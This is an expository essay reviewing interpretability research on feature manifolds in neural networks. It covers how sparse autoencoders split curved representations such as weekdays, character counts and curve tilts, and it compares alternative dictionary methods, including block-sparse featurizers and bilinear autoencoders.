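Engels and colleagues used these scores to search GPT-2. They grouped SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and scored the results. Out of 1,000 groups, those for days, twentieth-century years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. In each case, another dimension corresponded to how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape was closer to a cone than a circle.

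Irreducible doesn't mean continuous. Seven tight clumps with nothing between them pass both tests, and that is roughly what Engels and colleagues found.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues tested whether points could lie between the clumps for different days by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The representation of the early phrase shifted towards Sunday and that of the late phrase towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time.

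Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in *Spokes, not a Ring* but doubt that interpretation. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the hour moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model did represent the hour, but 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving an activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

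Another possibility is that points between days represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the day became less certain, the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. When the other day was more likely, the activation usually lined up with that day instead.

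Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the seven weekdays form separate clumps around a circle once the effect of the preceding text is removed. They took 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart, so the gaps between days seemed to be filled. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with every other weekday and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23, because the preceding text had shifted the whole circle without rotating it.

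Small changes to an early activation affected later layers least when the activation was near one of the seven days, and more when it was between them. This is weaker evidence, because having seven separate words for the days explains part of the pattern, and researchers don't fully understand why such insensitive regions form.

The case for seven discrete values is strong but covers only weekdays. Language has no word for a day between Monday and Tuesday, so we would expect gaps between weekdays more than between temperatures or colours. Gupta and colleagues make the same point and leave colours to future work.

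### Counting characters in a line

Text with a fixed line width provides a better candidate for a continuous feature. If lines can hold 50 characters and the current one has 42, a model has to start a new line before "aluminum." because the word, with its preceding space and its period, takes ten more. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks from a sequence of tokens with no visible layout.

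They took ordinary prose, wrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged the activations for each number of characters since the last line break, which gave 150 points. Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance in these points, which formed a twisting curve in those six dimensions.

Ten dictionary features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, followed the curve. One responded at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count increased. About two were active at a time. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

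The 150 counts probably lie on a curve because a curve in six dimensions fits them into a small space and keeps nearby counts close together. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart unless the line were very long. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

Representing the count on a curve also makes it easy to compare with the line width, which the model represents on a second curve. An *attention head*, a component that fetches information from earlier tokens, rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is therefore strongest when the line is nearly full. A single head couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. This method wouldn't work if the model represented the count as a single number, which can't be rotated.

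Character counts are whole numbers, but the model doesn't treat them as separate categories. Classifiers trained to read the count typically gave a nearby number, off by about five characters. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation was enough to change where the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The curve makes the rotation easier to see, but they could only draw it because they already knew which quantity to vary.

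### How an SAE divides a manifold

Ten features for a curve in six dimensions is fairly economical. Bhalla and colleagues asked how economical SAEs are in general. Like Fel and colleagues, they model an activation as a sum of points, one from each active factor's own range. They call this an *additive mixture of manifolds*:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few manifolds that are active

Here mᵢ is a point on manifold i, and fᵢ maps that point into activation space. If every manifold is a ray starting at zero, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to make definitions precise, but they don't claim that networks satisfy it.

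A manifold has two kinds of dimension. A point on a circle has one coordinate, its angle, but the circle itself takes up two dimensions of activation space. Let k be the number of dimensions that a manifold takes up. An SAE can represent it in three ways:

| Regime | Number of atoms | What happens along the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About k | The same atoms respond everywhere, in changing proportions |
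| Shattering | Many more than k | One atom after another responds, with little overlap |
| Dilution | Many more than k | Overlapping groups of redundant atoms respond |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of *tiling*, in which each atom covers part of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal encoder would achieve capture if k atoms span the manifold's dimensions, the reconstruction is accurate, and the cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. A trained encoder may not find this compact solution.

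They first tested this on artificial data made from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with six versions of each. They placed the 48 shapes at random orientations in 128 dimensions and built each activation by adding one point from each of four shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

They scored capture by keeping only a few atoms for each shape and measuring how well those atoms' strengths rebuilt the shape's contribution. The score was highest with about four active atoms. With fewer, each shape was split among atoms that it shared with unrelated shapes. With many more, several atoms duplicated one another. But even the best SAEs can't have captured every shape completely, because the shapes span about 2.6 dimensions on average and rebuilding four of them in full would take about ten atoms.

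Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. None achieved compact capture. As they added atoms, the reconstruction of a manifold kept improving well past k before it levelled off. The SAEs showed dilution, in which most atoms responded to a limited stretch of the manifold, many stretches had several atoms, and together the atoms rebuilt the curve from roughly straight pieces.

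The type of SAE affected where the pieces began and ended. The TopK SAE divided the space around the weekdays by angle, while the L1 SAE divided it with flat boundaries, as *Projecting Assumptions* would predict. An atom's boundaries are therefore poor evidence of boundaries in the network.

Dilution may also explain some of the instability between training runs. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, the atoms' directions matched poorly, but the overall pattern of strengths on any given manifold matched well. The SAEs had captured much the same curve but divided it differently among their atoms.

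### Grouping atoms by when they respond

If a colour wheel is spread over dozens of atoms, a researcher needs a way to find them without already knowing to vary colour. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by how similar their directions were. This worked for weekdays, but it can fail because atoms for opposite sides of a circle may point in opposite directions, and in the capture regime the atoms for one manifold may be perpendicular.

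Counting how often atoms activate together also has problems. An atom that is almost always active will coincide with every other atom. Two atoms may also coincide only because both tend to activate alongside a third. And when a manifold is shattered, the atoms that belong together rarely activate at the same time.

Bhalla and colleagues borrow the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They ignore how strong each atom is and record sᵢ = 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

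exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The *coupling* Jᵢⱼ accounts for the direct connection between atoms i and j, given the states of all the others. For example, if there are only two atoms and both have h = 0, they are both active or both inactive 88 per cent of the time with a coupling of 1, and 12 per cent of the time with a coupling of −1. With a coupling of 0, they are independent.

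A positive coupling means two atoms tend to respond together, as in capture, while a negative one means they tend to exclude each other, as neighbouring pieces of a shattered manifold do. Dilution produces both kinds. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that the atoms belong together, so the method groups atoms by the strength of their coupling, regardless of sign.

Bhalla and colleagues checked this on the top three atoms for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperatures). The couplings separated the three groups clearly, while the similarity of the atoms' directions and the correlation of their strengths did not. But a simpler measure, the chance that one atom is active given that another is, also separated them well, so this small test doesn't show that the Ising model is needed.

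When Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to a whole SAE, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group they hadn't looked for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The method works least well under dilution, because mixed couplings don't form clear groups. They regard it as a workaround until researchers have dictionaries designed for manifolds.

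### Can manifolds use up a dictionary?

Tiling could have a more serious cost. If an SAE keeps adding atoms to colours and dates, it may have none left for rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing N atoms among features so as to minimise

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of atoms it gets, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains. A discrete feature needs one atom, and a second gains nothing. With a manifold, each extra atom may allow a slightly finer tiling, so the loss keeps falling.

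Suppose the frequencies pᵢ fall in proportion to i^−(1+α) and the loss on each feature falls in proportion to n^−β. If β is larger than α, extra atoms on common manifolds soon stop being worthwhile, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times as wide would find only about 25 times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to cause such a shortfall. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and its loss fell slowly, an SAE with 100 million atoms found 3 million features.

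Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from the surface of a sphere. In high dimensions, the loss was still falling with more than 10,000 atoms. When the points' distance from the centre varied, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned a set of axes, with one atom for each direction along an axis because strengths can't be negative.

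The second case is probably closer to real networks, since features vary in intensity, as in the weekday cone. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that manifolds don't waste capacity on a large scale.

They also looked for crowding among the atoms of trained SAEs. If thousands of atoms tile one small manifold, many should point in nearly the same direction as a neighbour. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, few did. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. In an SAE for InceptionV1, a larger share of atoms had very close neighbours, but some of these may be duplicates.

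Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. The dilution in Llama shows that SAEs use more atoms than they need for a manifold, but it doesn't show that the number keeps growing with the size of the dictionary. To test this, someone could train much wider SAEs on the same layer and count the atoms that respond to years or colours.

### Positions that behave like states

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Features Emerge as Discrete States* that a network called Dora-VAE represents position in space discretely, even though position seems obviously continuous. Dora-VAE compresses a 3D object into 4,096 vectors, each tied to a point on the object, and rebuilds the shape from them. They ran it on 53,000 objects and trained a BatchTopK SAE with 512 atoms, about eight of them active per vector.

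Most atoms responded within stripes along one axis and were either clearly active or inactive, although three numbers would be enough to give a point's position. When Miao and colleagues removed one of these atoms, parts of the object vanished and reappeared somewhere else, without sliding there. When they replaced one atom with another for a different region, the parts moved there and kept their form. They made 848,000 such removals, each in steps of 5 per cent, and the error in the rebuilt shape tended to follow an S-curve, with most of the change in the middle.

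The stripes are weak evidence for discrete states, because an SAE that tiles a continuous range would also produce them. The jumps are stronger evidence, since they come from the network's own decoder. But removing one atom from a tiled manifold can produce an activation that no real object would cause, and the decoder's response to that activation may not be a good guide to how it handles ordinary positions. A fairer test would move a point gradually through space, record the real activations and check whether they clump, as Gupta and colleagues did with weekdays.

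### What can mislead the tester

Templates can make a feature look smoother than it is. If the sentences differ only in temperature, their activations should vary little in other ways, so the top principal components will almost certainly show temperature. The same pattern may be a tiny part of the variation in ordinary text. Averaging can also make a feature look smoother. If half the activations for an uncertain sentence are near Monday and half near Tuesday, their average lies between the two, where there are no activations. Gupta and colleagues separated such groups before averaging.

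Curve-fitting has a similar problem. A smooth curve through the average activations for the seven weekdays also passes through the points between them, whether or not the network ever produces those activations. For a quantity with many values, such as temperature, one could fit the curve to the even-numbered values and check whether the odd-numbered ones fall on it. Weekdays have too few values for this check, because all seven are needed to fit the curve.

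Plots in two or three dimensions can also add bends. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of points around a circle that each resemble only their near neighbours, which is possible in 150 dimensions. The circle develops ripples when it is projected down to five dimensions. Points some distance apart become negatively related, and points further apart become positively related again. A reader might mistake the ripples in a plot for a second, repeating property of the data. In Claude, the ripples also appear in similarities between the average activations, so they aren't just a product of plotting. Gurnee and colleagues think the model produces them by fitting many values into few dimensions.

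Even when a model represents a feature along a real curve, the curve may matter less to the model's computation than it appears to. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a small model to output the largest number so far in a sequence. The model represented the numbers 1 to 1,000 along a curve, but it compared them mainly by their projections onto a single direction and used the remaining dimensions to identify which number was largest. A linear probe recovered the numbers with an R² of 0.981, yet its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the one the model used for comparison.

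The word "manifold" implies more than the evidence supports. In mathematics, a one-dimensional manifold is a line or curve without gaps, so seven separate clumps for the weekdays don't form one. Bhalla and colleagues call their use of the word "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, with the working assumption that these structures meet the strict definition. That assumption is reasonable for temperatures and character counts, because the inputs are closely spaced, but it now looks wrong for weekdays.

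## Fitting features that have internal coordinates

Researchers can recover a manifold such as a colour wheel by grouping an SAE's atoms after training, but Goodfire, in *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, doubts that this is the most efficient method. The alternative is to group the atoms before training.

Fel and colleagues do this with a *block-sparse featurizer* (BSF), a dictionary whose units are small groups of atoms called blocks. They trace the idea to older work in statistics and neuroscience. In 2000, for example, Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer grouped image filters to model cells in the visual cortex that respond to an edge regardless of its exact position. Their model used only the overall strength of each group, while a BSF also keeps the position within the group.

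### How a block works

With 1,000 blocks of three atoms each, a BSF describes an activation x in four steps:

1. The encoder computes three coordinates for each block, which can be positive or negative.
2. It calculates each block's *norm*, which is the length √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²).
3. It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the coordinates of all the others to zero.
4. The decoder multiplies each atom in the active blocks by its coordinate and adds up the results.

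The reconstruction is therefore

x̂ = Σ D_g z_g, summed over the k active blocks

where the columns of D_g are the atoms of block g and z_g is its list of coordinates. The norm measures how strongly the feature is present, and the ratio of the coordinates gives its position. For example, a block of two atoms could represent curves like this:

| Curve | Coordinates | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Bold, tilted by 20 degrees | 0.94, 0.34 | 1 |
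| Faint, tilted by 20 degrees | 0.47, 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Bold, tilted by 35 degrees | 0.82, 0.57 | 1 |

In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found one block that covers curves at every tilt.

The rule for which blocks stay active must depend only on each block's norm, because the choice of axes within a block is arbitrary. The point (3, 4) becomes (5, 0) if we rotate the axes to line up with it, and rotating the atoms to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A rule that kept only blocks with a coordinate above 4.5 would drop the block when its coordinates are (3, 4) and keep it when they are (5, 0), although the norm is 5 in both cases. A ReLU has the same problem, because a further half-turn of the axes gives (−5, 0), which the ReLU would set to (0, 0), deleting the feature.

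### Three variants

Fel and colleagues derive this kind of sparsity from a simple probability model. Each feature is active with a small probability π. When it is active, its position is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V, and the activation also contains random noise with variance σ². The most probable description of x is then the one that minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π)

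Activating a block adds a penalty that is the same for every position inside it. The penalty is higher for rare features. It also rises with the number of dimensions, because V does, so a large block has to improve the reconstruction more to be worth activating.

Finding the exact minimum would mean searching through an enormous number of combinations of blocks. The three variants approximate it in different ways:

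| Variant | Coordinates before selection | Blocks that stay active |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | u = Wx + a | The k with the largest norms |
| Grassmannian | u_g = γD_gᵀx | The k with the largest norms |
| Group lasso | u = Wx + a | Those with a norm above a learned threshold θ_g |

The vanilla BSF learns its encoder weights W and offsets a separately from its atoms. The Grassmannian BSF uses the same atoms for encoding and decoding, with one learned scale γ. Within each block, its atoms have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so none can duplicate another. Training gradually disturbs the right angles, so Fel and colleagues restore them every 20 steps.

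The group lasso BSF also shrinks the blocks that it keeps:

z_g = max(0, 1 − θ_g/‖u_g‖) u_g

With a threshold of 2, the coordinates (3, 4) become (1.8, 2.4). The norm falls from 5 to 3, but the position stays the same. Training adds a penalty on the sum of the norms. This is the block version of the L1 penalty and, like L1, it makes strengths too small.

### A test with known features

To test whether BSFs recover the right features, Fel and colleagues built artificial activations from 128 known features. Half of these features were straight segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation had 128 entries and was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen features. They matched every feature to the block that best predicted its presence, then measured how well that block alone reconstructed the feature's contribution.

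The average R² was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three BSFs. A TopK SAE reached about 0.53, even though it could use as many atoms per feature as the feature had dimensions. The ceiling, calculated with advance knowledge of which features were active and where they lay, was 0.99.

The SAE fails because its sparsity limit makes tiling the circle with atoms more accurate overall than giving it two axes. Suppose 12 atoms are spaced 30 degrees apart around the circle. Any point on the circle is within 15 degrees of an atom, and that atom alone accounts for at least 93 per cent of the point's squared length (cos² 15° is 0.93). A second atom could account for the rest, but it would usually reduce the total error more if it represented another feature. In a BSF, both axes belong to one block, so using them counts only once towards the sparsity limit.

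This is strong evidence that BSFs work when activations are sums of a few low-dimensional features, but the data were constructed to satisfy that assumption, so the test can't show that real networks satisfy it. The data also contained no noise, and no features tended to occur together. The best vanilla BSF had four active blocks, the true number of features, which nobody knows for a real network.

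### Counting bits

With real activations there are no known features to compare against, and R² can't choose a block size because it rises with every atom, active block or dimension added. Fel and colleagues use *description length* instead. This is the number of bits it takes to send someone an activation to a given accuracy, using a dictionary that both sides have:

L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(coordinates) + L(remainder) + L(dictionary)/N

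C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k active blocks from G, so its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify which blocks are active. The remainder is whatever the reconstruction missed, and the bits needed to send the dictionary are spread over N activations. A coordinate takes about ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits, where σ² is its variance and δ is the allowed error. If the variance is 15 times the allowed error, the coordinate takes about 2 bits.

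Blocks can make the first term much smaller. Choosing 10 of 1,000 three-atom blocks takes about 78 bits, while listing 30 active atoms in an SAE with the same 3,000 atoms takes about 239 bits. Both then need 30 coordinates. This comparison assumes that each feature needs three coordinates. If all ten features were one-dimensional, the SAE could use ten atoms, which take about 94 bits to list, and its dictionary would have room for 3,000 features instead of 1,000.

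Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with block sizes from 1 to 32. A block size of 1 gives an ordinary dictionary of single directions. They allowed an error of 20 per cent of the variance, which does little harm to image classification. The Grassmannian BSF needed fewer bits than single directions at every width and sparsity, and its best block size was between 2 and 4. The best size for the vanilla BSF was between 1 and 3, so blocks had no advantage in some settings. Results for neighbouring sizes differed little, and Fel and colleagues trust only the general pattern.

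These comparisons don't quite test the indexing argument, because they held the number of blocks fixed rather than the number of atoms. A BSF with blocks of three therefore had three times as many atoms and active coordinates as the SAE. Both needed the same number of bits to specify which units were active, so the BSF must have done better because it saved more bits on the remainder than the extra coordinates and atoms added. Fel and colleagues also found that blocks improved reconstruction less in wider dictionaries, which can already cover a feature with several small blocks. A more direct test would compare, say, 8,192 blocks of two, 16 of them active, with 16,384 single atoms, 32 of them active.

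### How many dimensions a concept has

A block doesn't have to use all its dimensions. Fel and colleagues estimate how many it uses by calculating its *stable rank*, which is the total variation in its coordinates divided by the variation along their main axis. The stable rank is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and equals the block size if the variation is the same in every direction. For DINOv3, the average levelled off at about 3, even in blocks of 16 dimensions.

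The number of dimensions a block appears to use depends on the measure. Stable rank gives little weight to dimensions that vary much less than the main one. The *effective rank* gives them more weight, and it was about 60 to 66 per cent of the block size for vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of 16, or roughly ten dimensions. A typical block therefore seems to have about three prominent dimensions and several weaker ones. Three dimensions do not necessarily mean three varying quantities, since a helix occupies three dimensions but has only one coordinate.

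A block may also combine separate features that usually occur together, as the "red triangle" atom does. This is less harmful in a block than in a single atom, because the two coordinates still record how much of each feature is present. But the norm no longer shows which feature is present, and the block looks two-dimensional although neither feature is. Engels and colleagues' tests for irreducible features could help identify such blocks.

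A fixed block size makes this more likely, since every feature gets the same number of dimensions whether it needs one or ten. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues propose an autoencoder that estimates the number of dimensions from the data. However, their theory covers activations that each lie on one of several manifolds, not activations that are sums of points from several manifolds.

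Blocks also beat single atoms in two other comparisons on DINOv3. For each of 1,000 image classes, the best block detected the class better than the best SAE atom did, but the researchers used class labels to fit a direction within each block, while an atom has only one direction. With 64 units active per patch, maps of where blocks of four were active were also about five times smoother than maps for single atoms. Some of this improvement probably comes from using the block's norm, which can stay constant across a lawn while the coordinates change from light grass to dark. Spatial-SAE gets smoother maps by using the positions of patches, which a BSF does not use.

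### Coordinates without names

Because a block's axes are arbitrary, its individual coordinates have no meaning. Fel and colleagues replace them with the principal components of the block's contributions, ordered from most to least variation. They colour each image patch by using its first three components as amounts of red, green and blue, so patches with similar positions in the block have similar colours. One block ranges from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. The components distinguish the two, but a person still has to look at the images to work out how they differ, and the direction of greatest variation need not match any property that people have a word for.

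An earlier hypothesis would give positions more natural reference points. In DINOv2, according to Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, an activation may be a sum of mixtures of prototypes. A patch showing a rabbit might combine one mixture of animals, mostly rabbit, with a mixture of positions in the image and a mixture of depths. In symbols,

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1 for each active group i

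where aᵢⱼ is prototype j in group i and wᵢⱼ is its share of the mixture. They call this the *Minkowski representation hypothesis*, after the mathematical term for adding every point of one shape to every point of another. A block extends without limit in every direction, but a group of prototypes covers a bounded region with the prototypes at its corners. A position then has a readable description, such as 80 per cent rabbit and 20 per cent hare.

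The argument for this comes from how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads, which gives a sum of mixtures. But the vectors that a head averages are computed from the patches of the current image, so they change from one image to the next, while under the hypothesis the prototypes are the same for every image. A layer's activations also include the output of its MLP and of earlier layers.

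The researchers call their evidence preliminary. Mixtures of only ten prototypes per image reconstructed the activations about as well as an SAE with 32,000 atoms. Patches in one image have much in common, and the prototypes came from that image's own activations, which makes this less surprising. The researchers also found that a straight line between two activations soon leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close to it. Many curved arrangements would produce this result.

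Even if the hypothesis is true, activations from one layer may not be enough to identify the groups. A regular hexagon, for instance, is both the sum of two triangles and the sum of three line segments, so the same activations could come from two groups of three prototypes or three groups of two. In their 2025 paper, Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it.

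### Regions in language models

Fel and colleagues trained their BSFs on image networks and suspect that blocks would suit language and video poorly. Features in language and video may overlap, form hierarchies or depend on what came before, and a sum of independent blocks cannot represent these relationships. Researchers have therefore tried other multidimensional units on language models.

A *mixture of factor analysers* divides activation space into regions and gives each one its own coordinates. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model an activation in region c as

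x = μ_c + W_c z + noise

where μ_c is the centre of the region, the columns of W_c are the main directions in which activations vary around that centre, and z is the position along them. They trained models with up to 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma-2-2B, with ten directions per region. One region in Llama centres on the word "National", and its directions separate the contexts in which the word occurs. Another covers films, and its directions separate genres. As with blocks, only the space that the directions span is meaningful, because rotating them changes nothing.

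This model treats an activation as belonging to one region. If several regions are plausible, it averages their reconstructions, weighted by the probability that each region is the right one. Suppose one feature contributes (2, 0) and another contributes (0, 2), so the activation is (2, 2). A region along the first axis can reconstruct only (2, 0), and a region along the second only (0, 2). With equal weights, the average is (1, 1), half the actual activation. On the artificial data of Fel and colleagues, the method reached an R² of 0.38. When they kept its learned directions but added the contributions instead of averaging them, R² rose to 0.88.

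Yet the method does well on real language models. Shafran and colleagues report that moving an activation towards a region's centre steered the model better than SAE atoms did in most settings, often by a factor of two on their combined score for coherence and relevance. The method also beat a strong baseline trained on labels in five of eight tasks that test where a model stores a given piece of information. One region may be a good approximation when a single thing, such as the current word, dominates the activation, so a poor score on artificial sums is weak evidence against using a method on language models.

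SMixAE, another 2026 design for language models, is closer to a BSF. It computes a small set of coordinates for each of many groups and keeps the groups with the largest norms across a batch. It scored 0.71 on the same artificial data. Fel and colleagues raised the score to 0.85 by removing a step that shrinks negative values and selecting groups separately for each activation. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each helped.

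### Features made of squares

A *bilinear autoencoder* represents a region with a sum of squares. For weekdays around a circle of radius 1, one of its features could add the squares of the horizontal and vertical positions. The sum is cos²θ + sin²θ, which is 1 for every day, so a single feature responds to the whole circle. In general, the strength of a feature is

z = Σⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ · x)²

where the vⱼ are directions at right angles and the λⱼ are weights. The squared norm of a Grassmannian block is the same expression with all the weights equal. Bilinear features can also have unequal or negative weights, so one could respond to activations that extend along v₁ but not along v₂. The strength doesn't include the position, but a researcher can recover it by projecting the activation onto the directions.

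The autoencoder rebuilds the products of every pair of entries in the activation, because squaring x and −x gives the same result and so can't tell the two activations apart. An activation with 1,024 entries has about a million of these products. The computer never has to write them all out, because the training error depends only on the strengths of the features and how much the features overlap.

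In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained these models on Qwen3-0.6B and looked for groups of interacting features. They could get each group's main directions from the autoencoder's weights alone and needed text only to plot activations along them. In one group, the first digits of years formed a circle. They inspected about 50 groups and judged by eye that roughly half had some nonlinear structure, but these groups had already been selected for strong interactions.

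*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) makes grouping part of training. Each composite feature combines a few directions from a shared list. Unlike a BSF, the method sets only the total number of connections between features and directions, so some features can use more dimensions than others. On Qwen 3.5, composite features had a lower reconstruction error than single squared directions in all the layers tested, and five dimensions captured most composite features well. Removing the limit on connections reduced the error further, but most features then spread over nearly all the available dimensions. The features' low dimension is therefore partly a result of the limit, much as the best block size depends on the BSF variant.

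These features also don't solve the problem of repeatability. When Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparsity, individual features agreed by just 15 to 50 per cent, although the overall space they captured agreed by more than 90 per cent when the sparsity was similar. Gerasimov and colleagues found much the same with the unstable atoms of SAEs. A unit with several dimensions removes the arbitrary choice of axes within a feature, but training still determines where one feature ends and the next begins. Dooms and colleagues haven't yet tested whether removing a feature changes what the language model does, and they call this the most useful next step.

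## Measuring how much perceptual detail a description keeps

People can tell apart many more shades than they have names for. In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans argued from this that perception is finer-grained than thought, because he doubted that people have a separate concept for every shade they can distinguish. John McDowell replied that someone looking at a sample can think of it as "that shade", which is a concept "exactly as fine-grained as the experience" (quoted in *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content*). He added that this counts as a concept only if the person can recognise the shade again, at least briefly, once the sample is gone. Sean Kelly objected in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001) that someone might see that two shades differ and still be unable to recognise either of them a moment later. Neither side thinks that ordinary colour words cover everything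 we see. Descriptions of neural networks may also miss detail, but researchers can measure this by changing an image slightly and checking whether the description changes too.

### Ten neurons for every tilt

The curve neurons in InceptionV1 are the best-studied case. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten of them in one layer, using photographs and artificial curves drawn at every tilt. A neuron's response falls close to zero once the curve is about 45 degrees from the neuron's preferred tilt. Brightness, texture and colour make little difference. Weak responses mostly came from curves that were too flat or slightly off the preferred tilt, so even these responses contain information about the shape.

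Ten neurons around a full circle are 36 degrees apart on average, but together they can represent tilt much more finely than that. Suppose one detector prefers 0 degrees and another prefers 45, and each one's output is the cosine of the angle between the curve's tilt and its preferred tilt:

| Tilt of the curve | Output of the 0° detector | Output of the 45° detector | Preferred tilt of the strongest detector |
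|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.819 | 0° |
| 20° | 0.940 | 0.906 | 0° |
| 25° | 0.906 | 0.940 | 45° |
| 35° | 0.819 | 0.985 | 45° |

If we describe a curve at 20 degrees by naming the strongest detector, we get 0 degrees. But if we call the two outputs a and b, the tilt θ follows from their ratio:

tan θ = (b/a − cos 45°) / sin 45°

For 0.940 and 0.906 this gives 0.36, which is the tangent of 20 degrees. Errors of 0.01 in both outputs would shift the estimate by at most about 1.5 degrees. Fel and colleagues point out that human vision can also pick up differences finer than the spacing of its detectors, an ability called hyperacuity.

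Tilt is harder to read from real curve neurons. Cammarata and colleagues found that barely visible changes in a curve could shift a neuron's output by several standard deviations, which limits the precision of any reading. The ten neurons also leave two large gaps in the range of tilts. If only one neuron responds to a curve in a gap, there is no ratio to calculate, so the effects of tilt and boldness on its output can't be separated.

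### From separate detectors to one block

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained an SAE on the part of the layer that contains most of the curve neurons. Some atoms closely matched known neurons, and others responded to tilts between the ones those neurons detect. An SAE calculates its atoms from the neurons' outputs, so it can't add information. The layer must already have represented those tilts, using neurons that nobody had counted as ordinary curve detectors.

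Some of these are "double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different tilts. The SAE divided one of them mainly among three atoms, one for each tilt and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the combined atom grew weaker and the other two grew stronger. With the red triangle, a stronger penalty favours the combined atom instead. The difference is probably because colour and shape occur together, while a patch seldom contains both curves at once, so combining them doesn't reduce the penalty. Gorton offers these results as early examples, not a systematic study.

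Fel and colleagues found a single curve block that replaces all these atoms. They regard the separate atoms as an artefact of the SAE rather than a property of the network. That seems right for the places where one atom takes over from the next. But the neurons are part of the network, and each also covers only a limited range of tilts. The block describes what the neurons represent together, and doesn't show that the network lacks separate detectors.

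The block had 16 dimensions available, many more than a circle needs. As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's contribution m traces a closed loop, which can be written as a sum of waves called *harmonics*:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ)

Harmonic ω goes through its cycle ω times in one full rotation. The first three account for 89 per cent of the variance:

| Harmonic ω | Repeats every | Share of variance | Share × ω² |
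|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 59% | 59 |
| 2 | 180° | 18% | 72 |
| 3 | 120° | 12% | 108 |

I added the last column, which shows how much each harmonic contributes to the change in m when the tilt changes slightly. It is proportional to the average squared speed along the loop. The third harmonic contributes the most, despite having the smallest variance. Keeping only the first harmonic would preserve 59 per cent of the variance but only a quarter of the movement that these three produce. A description can therefore explain most of the variance and still separate nearby tilts poorly.

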